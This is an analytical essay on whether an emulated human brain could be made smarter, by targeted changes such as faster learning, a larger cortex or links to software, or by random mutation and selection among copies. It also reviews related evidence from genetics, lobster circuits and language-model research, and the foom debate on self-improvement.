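Genetic variation is a natural experiment in making small changes to brains, and it accounts for about half of the variation in intelligence scores. *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power* (van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues, 2026) analysed measured or estimated scores for about 490,000 people and found 620 independent common variants associated with them. Such variants typically shift a score by less than 0.1 standard deviations, or 1.5 points. Rare variants that damage certain genes lower scores by much more, roughly 4 to 15 points.

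Researchers have found no simple change that produces high intelligence, much as the argument from evolution predicts. Deary and colleagues know of no common genetic variant with an effect as large as that of one version of the gene *APOE*, which slightly lowers scores only in older people and accounts for about 1 percent of the variance among them.

But small effects could add up to a large gain. Suppose there are 600 variants, each with two equally common versions, and each copy of the better version raises a person's score by 0.01 standard deviations. Together they would explain 600 × 0.01² / 2, or 3 percent, of the variance. That is realistic, since predictions from DNA usually explain 4 to 7 percent. Everyone has two copies of each gene, so the average person would carry 600 of the 1,200 better copies. Someone with all 1,200 would score 600 × 0.01, or 6, standard deviations above average,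 which is 90 points.

That calculation assumes that the effects keep adding up far beyond the range of any living person, and nobody has data to test this. Some of the associations may also not reflect biological effects on thinking. Van den Berg and colleagues say their method of estimating missing scores probably let in some influence from factors such as socioeconomic status. Studies within families, which remove much of this problem, still find that common variants contribute substantially.

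The owners of an emulation couldn't simply copy these variants. Genes affect intelligence largely by building the brain over many years, and the scan records only the finished brain. The owners would have to find out what each variant does to synapses or cells and then imitate the result, but Deary and colleagues say that mechanistic explanations are lacking. Measuring such small effects would also take many runs. By the method used earlier, an effect of one point takes about 40 pairs of runs to detect when the copies share most of their noise, and an effect of 0.15 points would take about 1,700 pairs.

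### Faster learning

If the emulation can learn, its owners could multiply every lasting change in its synapses by, say, 1.2, or alter the conditions that trigger these changes.

The best-known evidence that this sort of change can work comes from mice. In 1999, Joe Tsien's group at Princeton genetically altered mice so that neurons in the forebrain made more NR2B, a protein that forms part of a receptor that lets a synapse detect when two neurons are active together. Receptors that contain NR2B stay open longer, and young animals have more of the protein than adults. The altered mice remembered objects longer than ordinary mice and learned more quickly where to find a hidden platform in a pool of water. Two years later, Min Zhuo's group reported that mice with the same alteration also reacted more strongly to lasting pain from inflammation.

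This is better evidence than any correlation with brain size, because the experimenters made the change themselves and compared the results. A single alteration improved several kinds of learning in a healthy animal. But remembering an object is very different from reasoning, and an alteration that helps a caged mouse might be harmful in the wild. Tsien's group chose the receptor because neuroscientists already had a theory of its role in learning, so the experiment shows what people can do with partial understanding.

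Faster learning has a cost that has nothing to do with biology. Suppose a synapse has to estimate some quantity from a series of noisy observations. After each observation x, it moves its estimate w part of the way towards it:

w_new = w + η(x − w)

The learning rate η sets how far the estimate moves with each new observation. At η = 0.1, half of an old error disappears after about 6.6 observations. The estimate keeps fluctuating as new observations arrive, and its variance levels off at η / (2 − η) times the variance of the observations, or 5.3 percent of it. Doubling η to 0.2 roughly halves the time, to 3.1 observations, but roughly doubles the variance, to 11.1 percent.

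The best learning rate depends on how noisy the evidence is and how fast the world changes. Someone learning mathematics from reliable textbooks meets far less noise than a hunter guessing where the deer will be, so a higher rate might suit the student. In Bostrom and Sandberg's terms, that would be a changed tradeoff. This is only a guess, because real synapses follow more complicated rules than the simple one described here, and faster learning could also overwrite old memories.

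### Stimulants, noise and fatigue

Chemicals such as dopamine and noradrenaline change how whole regions of the brain respond. Methylphenidate, the drug in Ritalin, works mainly by slowing the removal of these two chemicals after neurons release them. In a sufficiently detailed emulation, the owners could get the same effect by lowering the removal rate. They could do this in a single region, without risking harm to a heart or liver.

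These drugs have useful but limited effects in healthy people. According to *Stimulant abuse as a coping strategy*, amphetamines and methylphenidate make healthy volunteers more alert and attentive and shorten their reaction times. The benefits are larger in people who haven't slept, so better memory may just result from better attention. In 2020, Roberts and colleagues combined 47 studies of healthy adults who had slept normally. Methylphenidate improved performance by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and by about twice as much in tests of recall and sustained attention. Modafinil improved it by 0.12 on average, and they found no overall effect of amphetamine. On an IQ scale, 0.21 standard deviations would be about 3 points, but the trials tested separate skills and mostly single doses, so they don't show that the drugs raise general intelligence.

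Bostrom and colleagues explain such gains as a changed tradeoff between noticing and concentrating. Our ancestors needed to notice predators, while an office worker needs to concentrate on a spreadsheet for hours, and stimulants shift the brain towards concentration. An emulation in a safe virtual room could presumably shift further than a person who has to watch for traffic. But the further gain is probably small, because too much dopamine in the front of the brain impairs thinking, as does too little, and a healthy person's level is unlikely to be far from the best one.

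Noise is easier to change in an emulation than in a brain. When a signal reaches a synapse, the synapse often fails to pass it on, and a program can imitate this by drawing a random number each time. If a synapse passes on 30 percent of signals, the owners could make it pass on every signal at 30 percent of the original strength, which would remove the randomness and keep the average signal the same.

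It's hard to say whether that would help. Unreliable synapses may be a way to save energy, in which case an emulation could do without the noise and might think more precisely. But randomness could also help a brain try out alternatives or avoid depending too heavily on any one connection. Engineers often switch off random units while training an artificial network, because the network then performs better on new examples. The owners would have to test both less noise and more.

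Removing mental fatigue is a stronger candidate. Yudkowsky argues that there is no physical reason for people to have "internal fuel tanks" of mental energy. He suggests that willpower runs out because people who could always override temptation might have spent their lives on goals that did nothing for their reproduction. If he's right, mental stamina is limited because the limit helped people reproduce, and an emulation would lose nothing it valued by removing it.

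Bostrom and colleagues note that sleep has important functions besides saving energy and that scientists understand them poorly. If the brain uses sleep to store memories or rebalance its synapses, an emulation that never slept might gradually stop working well. Its owners could instead restore a copy saved when the emulation was fresh, but that copy would lack anything the emulation had learned since. Skipping sleep or restoring a copy would let the emulation work at its best for more of the day, but would not raise its peak performance.

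### Direct links to other software

Bostrom and colleagues say that silicon chips could have helped our ancestors think, but that evolution probably couldn't have built them. They add that this answer works only if evolution couldn't have produced the same benefit another way. It could perhaps have produced neurons that did fast arithmetic, but hunter-gatherers had little use for that. A link to a calculator therefore passes the test on both grounds.

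To make such a link, the owners would attach a program that reads the activity of chosen neurons, does a calculation, and feeds the answer back as activity in other neurons. However, nobody would know which pattern of activity means "4,096" to this particular brain. Showing the answer on a virtual screen would be easier, but it would give the emulation nothing that a person with a computer doesn't have.

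A direct link to software would save the time spent on typing and reading. Suppose it cuts each calculation from ten seconds to one. Someone who needs one calculation a minute would save nine seconds a minute. Someone whose idea depends on a thousand calculations in a row would finish them in 17 minutes instead of almost three hours, and might try ideas they would otherwise have dropped. So the benefit depends on how often the brain waits for the software.

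An emulation that learns might work out the code for itself. People who receive a cochlear implant, which stimulates the hearing nerve through a couple of dozen electrodes at most, often need months of practice before they understand speech well. The owners could connect the program to neurons near the senses and let the emulation practise in the same way. They wouldn't need to understand the code it learned, but the emulation's rules for slow learning would have to be accurate.

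### A cortex with ten times as many neurons

In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Byrnes mentions a cortex with ten times as many neurons only in passing. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, so an emulation would need about 144 billion more.

The data on brain size can't predict how intelligent a brain ten times the usual size would be, because the correlation between size and intelligence comes from brains that all lie within a few standard deviations of each other. The standard deviation of brain volume is roughly a tenth of the average, so the larger brain would be about 90 standard deviations above average. Extrapolating at 3.6 points per standard deviation gives an unreliable prediction that its owner would score 324 points above average.

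Human evolution is more informative. The brain grew rapidly in our ancestors, and Bostrom and colleagues take this as a sign that fairly simple genetic mechanisms control its size. If so, evolution made the brain much larger without redesigning each circuit, and the extra cells were evidently useful enough to justify the extra food they required. But those brains wired themselves as they grew, and natural selection removed the failures over many generations. The human brain is also only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's.

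The owners would first have to work out where to connect the new cells. If they chose the connections at random, the extra signals could set off something like an epileptic seizure. A safer method is to replace each neuron with ten duplicates, which they could do in at least two ways.

The owners could give the brain ten copies of its cortex. Each copy would have only its own internal connections, and all ten would share the rest of the brain, sending it signals at a tenth of the normal strength. The cortex would then have ten times as many synapses. Alternatively, each copy of a cell could connect to all ten copies of every partner cell. Ten synapses of strength w/10 would replace each old synapse of strength w, so the total input to each receiving cell would stay at 10 × w/10 = w. The cortex would then have a hundred times as many internal synapses, because it would have ten times as many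 cells and each would receive ten times as many synapses from other cortical cells.

Engineers use a similar method to widen artificial networks without losing what they have learned. The emulation should likewise start with its old memories and abilities, and for the same reason it would be hardly more intelligent. If the duplicates had independent noise, averaging ten of them would shrink the random variation by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten, but this would help only if noise was limiting the brain's performance. With ten separate copies, even this benefit might not last, because chaos could soon lead them to follow different trains of thought while sharing one body.

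To become more intelligent, the emulation would have to put the new cells to new uses. Two neurons with identical inputs, outputs and learning rules will keep changing in identical ways unless something makes them differ, such as noise or small random changes to their synapses. The emulation's own learning rules would then determine whether the duplicates gradually took on separate functions or kept returning to the same one. Those rules are also an adult's, and adults learn some things, such as the sounds of a new language, less readily than children do.

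The alternative is to train the larger cortex from the beginning, which is what Byrnes has in mind. Every cell could then take on a function as the brain developed, but the result would be a new person without the original's memories. The owners would also need to know how a newborn's cortex is wired, which a scan of an adult doesn't show, and the new person would need a childhood. If ten times as many synapses cost ten times as much to run, the earlier estimate of $40,000 an hour becomes $400,000. An eighteen-year childhood would then cost about $63 billion at human speed, or about $13 billion at five times human speed if the hourly price stayed the same.

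Even then, one childhood might not contain enough experience for the brain to make good use of so many cells. Larger language models learn more than smaller ones from the same text, but the advantage shrinks unless the amount of text also grows. Nobody knows whether the cortex behaves similarly.

Knowing the learning algorithm would make almost every step easier. In a reverse-engineered emulation, the size of the cortex might be not much more than a setting in the code. The developers would know which connections the algorithm needs at the start and which it learns. They could work out how to scale the initial strengths of the connections and the learning rate so that activity in a larger cortex neither died away nor ran out of control. They could also work out whether other parts of the brain, such as the hippocampus, would have to grow too.

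People who understood the cortex's learning algorithm could test whether a larger cortex is worth having before they paid for one. They could train cortexes of a hundredth, a tenth and a third of the normal size and see whether performance kept rising. Developers of language models use small trial runs like this to decide how large a model to build. A scanned brain comes in only one size, so people who had copied it without understanding the algorithm would have to start with the expensive experiment of enlarging its cortex.

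## Improving a brain by trial and selection

People who can't tell which change would improve a brain could still make many random changes, test the results and keep the best. In August 2016, a contributor to an internet forum proposed doing this to emulated brains with evolutionary algorithms, search methods that imitate mutation and natural selection. The contributor thought emulations could probably run such algorithms on themselves, selecting for general intelligence, and so set off an intelligence explosion, a runaway series of improvements. This method requires less understanding of the brain than any other route to a more intelligent emulation, because it needs only a way to tell a better brain from a worse one.

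### How selection among copies would work

The owners would start by copying the emulation's saved state, say a hundred times. In each copy, a program would change some of the parameters at random. The copies would run for a while, because brains need time to adjust. For example, people who wear glasses that turn their view upside down are nearly helpless at first but manage well after about a week. Every copy would then take the same reasoning test. The owners would keep the one with the highest score and make the next hundred copies from it. Nobody would have to know why a copy did well. The method would work even on an emulation with fixed synapses.

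People might be able to improve emulations this way without understanding intelligence well enough to build an artificial mind from scratch, just as farmers bred cows that gave more milk long before anybody knew about genes. One reader of the proposal disagreed, replying that anyone able to make such improvements would probably have that understanding.

Hanson's objection in *The Age of Em* is more serious. The forum contributor summarises it as saying that brains are fragile and people don't understand them well enough to choose good changes, so any change will probably do harm. The contributor answered that brains are surprisingly tough, since some people function after losing a hemisphere and electrical stimulation can improve performance at narrow tasks. According to the contributor, Hanson wasn't very confident that selection would fail, but he didn't expect it to dramatically affect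 a society of emulations.

Trial and selection works only if the brain can tolerate random changes, but it also depends on how often those changes help and by how much. A piano with ten broken strings can still play most tunes, but loosening its strings at random won't improve it.

### Why most random changes do harm

In 1930, the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher devised a geometric model that gives a rough answer. Treat each adjustable parameter as one dimension of a space, so that a brain is a single point in it. Somewhere in the space is the best possible setting, at a distance z from the brain, and the closer the brain is to that optimum, the better it works. A random change moves the brain a distance r in a random direction. If θ is the angle between that direction and the direction of the optimum, then

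new distance² = z² + r² − 2zr cos θ

The brain improves only if the new distance is less than z, which requires cos θ to be greater than r/2z. In two or three dimensions, a small random move has a good chance of meeting this condition. With many dimensions, however, almost every direction is nearly at right angles to the one that leads to the optimum. The values of cos θ cluster around zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√n for n dimensions, so the chance that a change helps is

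P = 1 − Φ(r√n / 2z)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

If an emulation has 10,000 adjustable parameters, a change that moves it by a hundredth of its distance from the optimum (r/z = 0.01) has about a 31 percent chance of improving it. A change ten times larger has a chance of about 3 in 10 million.

Very small changes achieve very little. If the brain is a distance z from the optimum, a move of size r at an angle θ to the direction of the optimum brings it closer by about r cos θ − r²/2z. Among 100 random directions in n dimensions, the best has a cos θ of about 2.51/√n, because the highest of 100 random draws lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. With the best choice of r, the best copy covers 2.51²/2n of the distance to the optimum, which is 0.03 percent when n is 10,000. Covering half the distance would take about 2,200 rounds,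 or 220,000 altered copies, even with a perfect test.

If only 100 parameters mattered and a map of the brain showed which, 22 rounds would be enough.

Fisher's model greatly simplifies the problem by assuming that there is one optimum and that every parameter matters equally. In a real brain, many parameters probably have little to do with reasoning, which would make the search easier than a search over 10,000 dimensions would be. But the search would be harder if natural selection has already brought the brain close to the best setting for its design, because z would then be small and even a modest change would overshoot.

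### The gain from one round, and its price

A formula that animal breeders also use gives the expected result of one round:

gain = average effect of a change + i × spread × √reliability

The spread is the standard deviation of the true effects across copies. The number i is how many standard deviations the winner stands above the average, which is 2.51 for the best of 100. Reliability is the share of the variation in test scores that comes from real differences between the copies rather than luck. The formula includes it because the copy with the highest score is usually both good and lucky.

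Suppose random changes to a hundred copies lower reasoning by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the test has a reliability of 0.64. Choosing the copy with the highest score would then give an expected gain of −5 + 2.51 × 3 × 0.8, or about 1 point. Only about five of the hundred copies would really be better than the original.

A test that reliable takes time. In the earlier example, one person's score varied between sittings with a standard deviation of 5 points. Averaging five sittings would bring the reliability to about 0.64, and if each sitting lasts eight hours, each copy has to run for 40 subjective hours. Testing 100 copies would then cost $160 million at human speed, at $40,000 per subjective hour, or $32 million at five times human speed, at $8,000 per subjective hour. The 2016 proposal also notes that each round would be slow in subjective time unless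 someone finds a quicker way to judge a brain than giving it hard problems.

The values for the average harm, the spread and the reliability are all assumed rather than measured, so the table below shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. The test noise is constant except where a copy takes the test only once.

| Assumption changed | Reliability | Expected gain in points | Cost of the round |
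|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | +1.0 | $32–160 million |
| Average harm is 3 points | 0.64 | +3.0 | $32–160 million |
| Average harm is 7 points | 0.64 | −1.0 | $32–160 million |
| Spread is 2 points | 0.44 | −1.7 | $32–160 million |
| Spread is 4 points | 0.76 | +3.7 | $32–160 million |
| One eight-hour sitting per copy | 0.26 | −1.1 | $6.4–32 million |
| 1,000 copies | 0.64 | +2.8 | $320 million–1.6 billion |

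The average harm from a change and the spread of effects around that average determine whether the method works, and nobody has measured either for any brain. Making more copies is a poor substitute for finding better changes. Spending ten times as much adds less than two points, because the best of 1,000 copies is only 3.24 standard deviations above average.

When the expected gain is negative, the owners should keep the original, but they might not realise that the gain is negative. With a single sitting per copy, the winner would appear almost 10 points better than the original but on average be about a point worse. The owners would therefore have to test the winner again with new questions before building on it. They could save money by giving all the copies a short test and spending the full 40 hours only on the ten most promising.

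The assumed figures may also be too generous. Suppose the optimum is 100 points above the original brain and scores fall linearly with distance from the optimum. In Fisher's model, random changes would then lower scores by an average of 5 points, with a spread of 3, only if about 110 parameters matter. If 10,000 matter, random changes of one fixed size could not give the copies a spread of more than one point, however large the changes were.

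### What breeders can do that mutation can't

Breeders have a large advantage over someone who mutates an emulation. They choose among differences that already exist between healthy animals, so the offspring are on average about as good as the parents. This removes the −5 from the formula, and every round makes progress.

Selection has worked on learning ability in rats. From the late 1920s, the psychologist Robert Tryon bred rats according to how many wrong turns they took in a maze, mating the best performers with each other and the worst with each other. After about seven generations, the two lines' scores hardly overlapped. Tryon did not know which genes he was selecting or what they did to the brain. But in 1949, Lloyd Searle tested the descendants on other tasks and found that the "maze-bright" rats were not generally cleverer. They seemed to differ from the "maze-dull" rats partly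 in how hungry they were for the reward and how much the apparatus frightened them. Similarly, if the owners of an emulation selected copies for their puzzle scores, they could easily end up with copies that were more patient with puzzles but no more intelligent.

Natural differences between people offer a much larger gain than mutation does. By the earlier figures for human test scores, the top scorer among 100 volunteers would have a true ability about 36 points above average, so it would help to choose carefully whom to scan. This selection can't be repeated over generations, however, because scanned brains don't have children. The nearest equivalent would be to mix the parameters of several emulations, and research on lobsters suggests that this could go badly.

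### Twenty million versions of one circuit

Researchers still struggle to fully explain the neurons that drive a lobster's stomach muscles. These neurons include a circuit whose cells fire in bursts in a fixed order. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) reduced this circuit to three model neurons joined by seven synapses. They gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, from no effect to almost complete control of the receiving cell, and made five or six versions of each neuron. They then simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

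In 20 percent of them, the neurons burst in the right order. The team then compared 15 features of each rhythm, such as the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 percent, all 15 features were within the lobsters' normal range. These successful circuits had little else in common. They included every combination of the model neurons, and six of the seven synapses could have any of the strengths tested. The seventh was almost always weak, as it is in real lobsters. In one pair of circuits with almost indistinguishable rhythms, all the conductances that the team compared differed at least threefold. (A conductance measures how easily current flows through a synapse or a type of ion channel.)

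Evolutionary searches give the same result. For *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, researchers evolved simplified versions of this circuit that all burst in the same sequence, yet seven of their 15 parameters spanned more than 94 percent of the allowed range.

Whether real lobsters vary so much is a separate question. Nowotny and Rabinovich challenged the conclusion that animals build their circuits with widely varying parameters, and questioned whether a database of models is the right way to test it (*Models Wagging the Dog*). Grashow, Brookings and Marder therefore turned to experiments. Their results support at least the idea that synapses can make up for differences in how excitable the neurons are (*Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*, 2010).

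Fisher's assumption of a single optimum seems wrong, at least for this circuit, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to improve an emulation. Many settings work well, and a brain's parameters can change a lot without the brain losing its abilities.

These settings work only in combination. Prinz and colleagues found that circuits with identical synapses produced very different rhythms when their neurons differed, and concluded that the output depends on the correlated values of many conductances. A change that helps one emulation may therefore harm another. Copying a receptor density from a brilliant person's emulation into someone else's could upset a balance instead of passing on the ability. Even within a single emulation, a change that failed earlier might work after other parameters have changed, and two changes that each helped might do harm together. Testing every pair isn't feasible,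 because 10,000 parameters form about 50 million pairs.

Testing one change at a time would still find any change that helps by itself, and those are the changes to look for first. Randomly changing many parameters at once could in principle also find useful combinations, but Fisher's model explains why it rarely would.

Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025), in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, measured how a working circuit responds to random changes, which is closer to what would happen to a mutated emulation. They used an evolutionary algorithm to find 100 working versions of the lobster circuit, each with 34 conductances, 27 in the neurons and seven in the synapses. For each version, they multiplied each conductance in either the neurons or the synapses by a random factor, and repeated this 1,000 times for each of several ranges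 of factors. At the widest range, a conductance could fall to zero or double.

The proportion of circuits that kept their rhythm fell as the changes grew. Some of the 100 versions were much more sensitive than others, but in every one, changes to the neurons did more harm than changes to the synapses. If the same is true of human brains, the owners of an emulation would lose fewer copies by mutating synapses rather than neurons. They wouldn't necessarily gain more, since a change that preserves the rhythm has neither harmed nor improved anything. Fournier and colleagues altered far more of their circuit's parameters at once than a cautious experimenter would, and three neurons have much less spare capacity than a brain.

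How Fournier and colleagues found the 100 working circuits is evidence in favour of selection. Researchers used to tune such models painstakingly by hand, but the algorithm did it automatically, with no theory of how the parameters should fit together. However, Fournier and colleagues knew exactly what rhythm they wanted, whereas nobody has a recording of superhuman reasoning to match. A computer could also score each of their attempts from a short simulation of only three cells.

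### Chiang's objection

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang doubts that minds can make themselves smarter. In *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, an essay published in the New Yorker in 2021, he points out that people, with about 86 billion neurons each, still can't fully explain the behaviour of a worm with 302. He therefore sees little hope of a brain understanding itself. Some might reply that people could raise a mind's intelligence without fully understanding it. Chiang answers that this assumes brains and programs have undiscovered features that can be adjusted to increase intelligence, and he says it isn't clear that there are many good candidates.

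The genetic evidence partly supports him, since it shows hundreds of tiny effects and no single large one. But selection can still work by adding up small changes, even if nobody can explain their effects, as natural selection did when it produced the human brain. That took an enormous number of lives, but it shows that a more intelligent mind doesn't have to come from somebody who understands minds.

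Artificial neural networks are a more recent counterexample. A language model starts with random parameters and produces gibberish. Training turns it into a system that can write programs and solve mathematical problems, yet its developers can't explain most of what the trained parameters do, as the attempt to trace the workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku showed.

But these developers do understand part of their system. They designed the network's layers, they know how training changes the parameters, and they chose the score that training raises. They don't understand what the network has learned. Byrnes makes the same distinction for the brain, between its learning algorithms and what one person has learned. Language models show only that people who understand a mind's learning algorithm can improve it without understanding what it has learned. The owners of an emulation built from parts alone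 would understand neither the learning algorithm nor what the brain had learned.

### What training has that blind mutation lacks

When a language model predicts the next word of a text, a program compares the prediction with the actual word and calculates an error. It then works backwards through the network to calculate how a small change in each parameter would alter that error. The list of these effects is called the gradient. Calculating it takes only about two or three times as much computing as making the prediction, even for a network with billions of parameters. The program then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

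Random mutation can find that direction only by chance. Changing each parameter separately could provide the same information as a gradient, but an emulation with 10,000 parameters would need 10,000 extra runs for each step.

Scoring a language model is also much cheaper. It gets a score for every word of its training text, which can run to trillions of words. An emulation that spends 40 hours answering 2,000 questions costs $320,000 to $1.6 million to run, or $160 to $800 an answer. Each answer may also be scored only as right or wrong, whereas a language model's error shows how far off it was.

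It might be possible to train an emulation with gradients. Lappalainen and colleagues trained their model of the fly's visual system this way, but a human emulation that had to reason would present harder problems.

One problem is that a spiking neuron's response has no derivative at its threshold. In small spiking networks, engineers get around this by treating the response as smooth during the backward calculation. Nobody knows how well this would work in a brain with 86 billion neurons.

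Memory is another problem. Working backwards through a ten-second task in steps of a tenth of a millisecond means revisiting 100,000 states of the brain. If each state takes up a petabyte, saving them all would take 100,000 petabytes. The program could save a few and recompute the others as needed, but every training step would then take several times as much computation.

Chaos is probably the worst problem. Suppose a small difference between two runs of an emulation doubles every 50 milliseconds, an invented but not absurd figure. After ten seconds it would in theory have grown by a factor of about 10^60. In practice the two runs become unrelated long before then, and the calculated gradient is a gigantic number that is useless for deciding which way to move the parameter. So gradients might help the owners sharpen an emulation's hearing or face recognition, which take a fraction of a second,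 but would be far less useful for improving how it thinks about a problem for an hour.

The owners could avoid these obstacles by training an artificial network to imitate the emulation, then training the imitation further. But the imitation might be only a simulation, in which case the owners would have improved something other than the emulation.

Researchers could also teach the emulation. A brain that can learn already adjusts its own synapses in response to success and error, without any outside calculation. An emulation with accurate rules for slow learning could study for years, even if nobody knew how those rules worked. But schools already teach biological brains, and pupils gain mainly knowledge and particular skills.

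### Learning from the failures

Evolutionary methods can approximate a gradient more closely than the 2016 proposal does. Keeping only the best of 100 copies discards what could be learned from the other 99. If a copy did badly, its changes were probably harmful, and reversing them should help. A program can therefore combine all 100 sets of changes, giving each a positive weight if the copy scored above average and a negative weight if it scored below. Engineers call such methods evolution strategies.

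In Fisher's model, with 10,000 parameters and a perfect test, one step in the combined direction can cover about 0.5 percent of the distance to the optimum, compared with 0.03 percent for keeping the best copy. Getting halfway there would then take about 140 rounds instead of 2,200. At $32 to $160 million a round, this would still cost $4.5 to $22 billion, and an imperfect test would raise the cost. That is far beyond any laboratory's budget for a neuroscience experiment, but no longer absurd for a large industry that expects to profit from the result.

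Qiu and colleagues tried the method on language models in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025). They adjusted every parameter in models with up to several billion parameters, using only 30 altered copies per round and no gradients. On a puzzle that involves reaching a target number by arithmetic, their models did better than ones trained with standard reinforcement learning. If every parameter mattered equally, as in Fisher's model, 30 copies would have made almost no progress in a space with billions of dimensions. The likely explanation is that once a model is well trained, only a few directions make much difference to a given task. The same might be true of an emulated brain, in which case 10,000 dimensions is too pessimistic.

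*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) is even closer to the forum proposal. Gan and Isola added random changes to the parameters of trained language models, scored the altered copies on a task, kept the best ones and combined their answers by vote. Helpful changes were extremely rare in small models but common in large, well-trained ones, where this simple procedure could compete with standard training methods. So random changes can improve a complicated system that nobody fully understands.

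The same may not be true of a brain, although its larger size and decades of learning are reasons to expect it. Gan and Isola's improved copies were specialists, each better at certain tasks, whereas the proposal is to select for general intelligence. Some of the gains may also have come from giving answers in the required form rather than from better reasoning. And each copy could be tested in only minutes on a few processors. The experiment makes the assumed average harm of 5 points look less certain, but it doesn't show what the right figure would be for neurons.

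Other evolutionary systems replace blind changes with edits proposed by language models. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, language models edit a computer program and automatic tests determine which versions survive. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969. It also sped up an operation used in training Google's Gemini models, which shortened the training by about 1 percent. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang and colleagues applied a similar procedure to a programming assistant that edited its own code. The share of real software problems it solved in a standard test rose from 20 to 50 percent.

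In the second case, the language model inside the assistant never changed. The assistant improved its tools and working methods, as a person might by reorganising an office. An emulation could do this, but so could the person it came from. Both systems also relied on language models that could read the code and make informed guesses about what to edit. An emulation's parameters can't be read that way, even if each one is labelled.

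Even so, someone who knew the literature on a particular receptor could guess better than chance. If informed proposals raised the proportion of helpful changes from 5% to 20% while the spread stayed at 3 points, the average harm would fall from 5 points to about 2.5. Under the selection formula, the expected gain from a round of 100 changes would then rise from 1 point to about 3.5. Testing 1,000 blind changes instead would raise it to only 2.8 points.

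## Speed, copies and whether gains would compound

If selection raised an emulation's reasoning score by a few points, its owners could have it look for the next improvement. If each improvement made the next one easier to find, the process would be recursive self-improvement. The owners could also get more work out of the emulation without improving its reasoning, by running it faster or copying it. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, treats speed and intelligence as independent, so a mind that only runs faster doesn't count as more intelligent.

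One way to distinguish a better mind from a faster or copied one is to ask whether the original person could have done the same work with more time. An emulation that runs five times faster finishes a five-year project in one year, but the person would have finished it too. A thousand copies can read a thousand papers in an afternoon, but they won't follow a proof that the person could never have followed. A better mind might have an idea that the original would never have had.

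Speed and intelligence could still reinforce each other. Chalmers describes a machine that takes two years of its own time to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. The successor needs one calendar year for the next design, and the one after that needs six months. Because 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on never exceeds 4, infinitely many generations would fit into four years. Chalmers accepts that physics would eventually stop the process. The example also assumes that every generation can add another 10 percent to intelligence with the same amount of work, and that none of the work has to wait for anything slower than thought.

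### Cheaper emulations and copied engineers

In his November 2008 blog post "Emulations Go Foom", Robin Hanson described what he expected to happen after a company got its first emulation working. The post and the replies to it are in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson thought the company would first aim for accuracy at almost any cost, then try to make the emulation cheaper. Programmers would take many kinds of shortcut in the code, checking each time that the emulation was still sane. He expected them to cut the cost by several orders of magnitude quite easily, mostly through many small savings, before more became hard to find.

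Hanson didn't expect the leading company to be much more than a year ahead of its rivals. He thought the world economy would settle into a new, faster rate of growth, as it had after the arrival of farming and industry. He also expected people to try reorganising emulated minds, but thought they would soon use up the easy gains and find the rest very hard.

Carl Shulman, who writes about the future of AI, replied in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (Shulman, 2008) that copying would change who did the research. He pointed out that the company would at some point pay less to run an emulated engineer than to hire a human one. It could then let one copy study a new field at high speed and duplicate that copy many times. From then on, progress would depend on the supply of computers rather than experts.

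Shulman expressed this as an equation:

ds/dt = h × e

The stock of knowledge, s, is measured in years of work spent improving emulations. The amount of hardware is h, and e is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. As s grows, the code improves and e rises. For example, hardware that runs 1,000 emulated researchers adds 1,000 years of work to s each year. If they make the code twice as efficient, the same hardware can run 2,000 researchers.

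Shulman thought a government could supply enough computers for millions of copies. Because a few thousand people had been making good progress, he expected a workforce that large to set off an intelligence explosion. Hanson objected that a company using its copies for research gives up the money it could earn by renting them out. Yudkowsky answered that the company would still get its researchers at cost, while its rivals paid the market price. That dispute is more about which company would win than about whether the gains would compound.

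By the earlier estimates, emulation would have to become much cheaper before Shulman's argument applies. At $40,000 an hour, an emulated engineer running at human speed costs 400 times as much as a human engineer paid $100 an hour. If it ran at five times human speed for the same hourly price, each hour of its thought would still cost 80 times as much. A thousandfold saving would cut the cost to $40 an hour, and 100,000 processors could then run 5,000 engineers instead of five. But the $40,000 estimate already assumes large savings from better software, so it includes some of Hanson's easy gains.

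How many copies of the first emulation could run early on would depend on how cheap computing had become. Anders Sandberg discusses this in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of a talk he gave with Shulman. If computing power is the last thing researchers need, the first emulation will use most of what its builders can afford, and copies will multiply only as fast as new computers arrive. If neuroscience delays the project for decades while computers keep improving, the builders could run many copies almost at once.

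Nothing in this exchange requires any individual emulation to reason better. Yudkowsky described Hanson's scenario as "more of the same but faster", which fairly describes cheaper code. Shulman's workforce would be better on average than a human one because the company would copy its best people, but the best copy would be no more intelligent than the best person scanned.

Yudkowsky also argued that anyone who could make emulations a thousand times more efficient without driving them insane could upgrade them too, but this doesn't follow. A programmer can test a shortcut by checking that the emulation's behaviour hasn't changed in any important way, whereas someone trying to improve the mind has no example of an improved one to compare it with. Hanson replied that most of the efficiency gains he expected would come from removing detail that the first emulation hadn't needed. Knowing which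 details a mind can do without doesn't show where it could be improved.

### Why a better emulation need not be a smarter one

Chalmers calls a way of making intelligent systems "extendible" if people can easily improve it and the improved version produces systems that are more intelligent. He thinks machine learning probably qualifies, because a better learning algorithm or longer training should produce a more capable system. Human reproduction reliably produces intelligent beings, but it isn't obviously extendible because, as Chalmers points out, better sex doesn't produce more intelligent babies.

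He puts brain emulation in the same class as reproduction. The aim is to copy a particular brain, so better scanning and more accurate update rules produce a more faithful copy. An early emulation with many errors would probably reason worse than the person it came from. Its test scores would rise as its builders corrected the errors, but they should level off near that person's own score, because even a perfect copy would reason only as well as the original.

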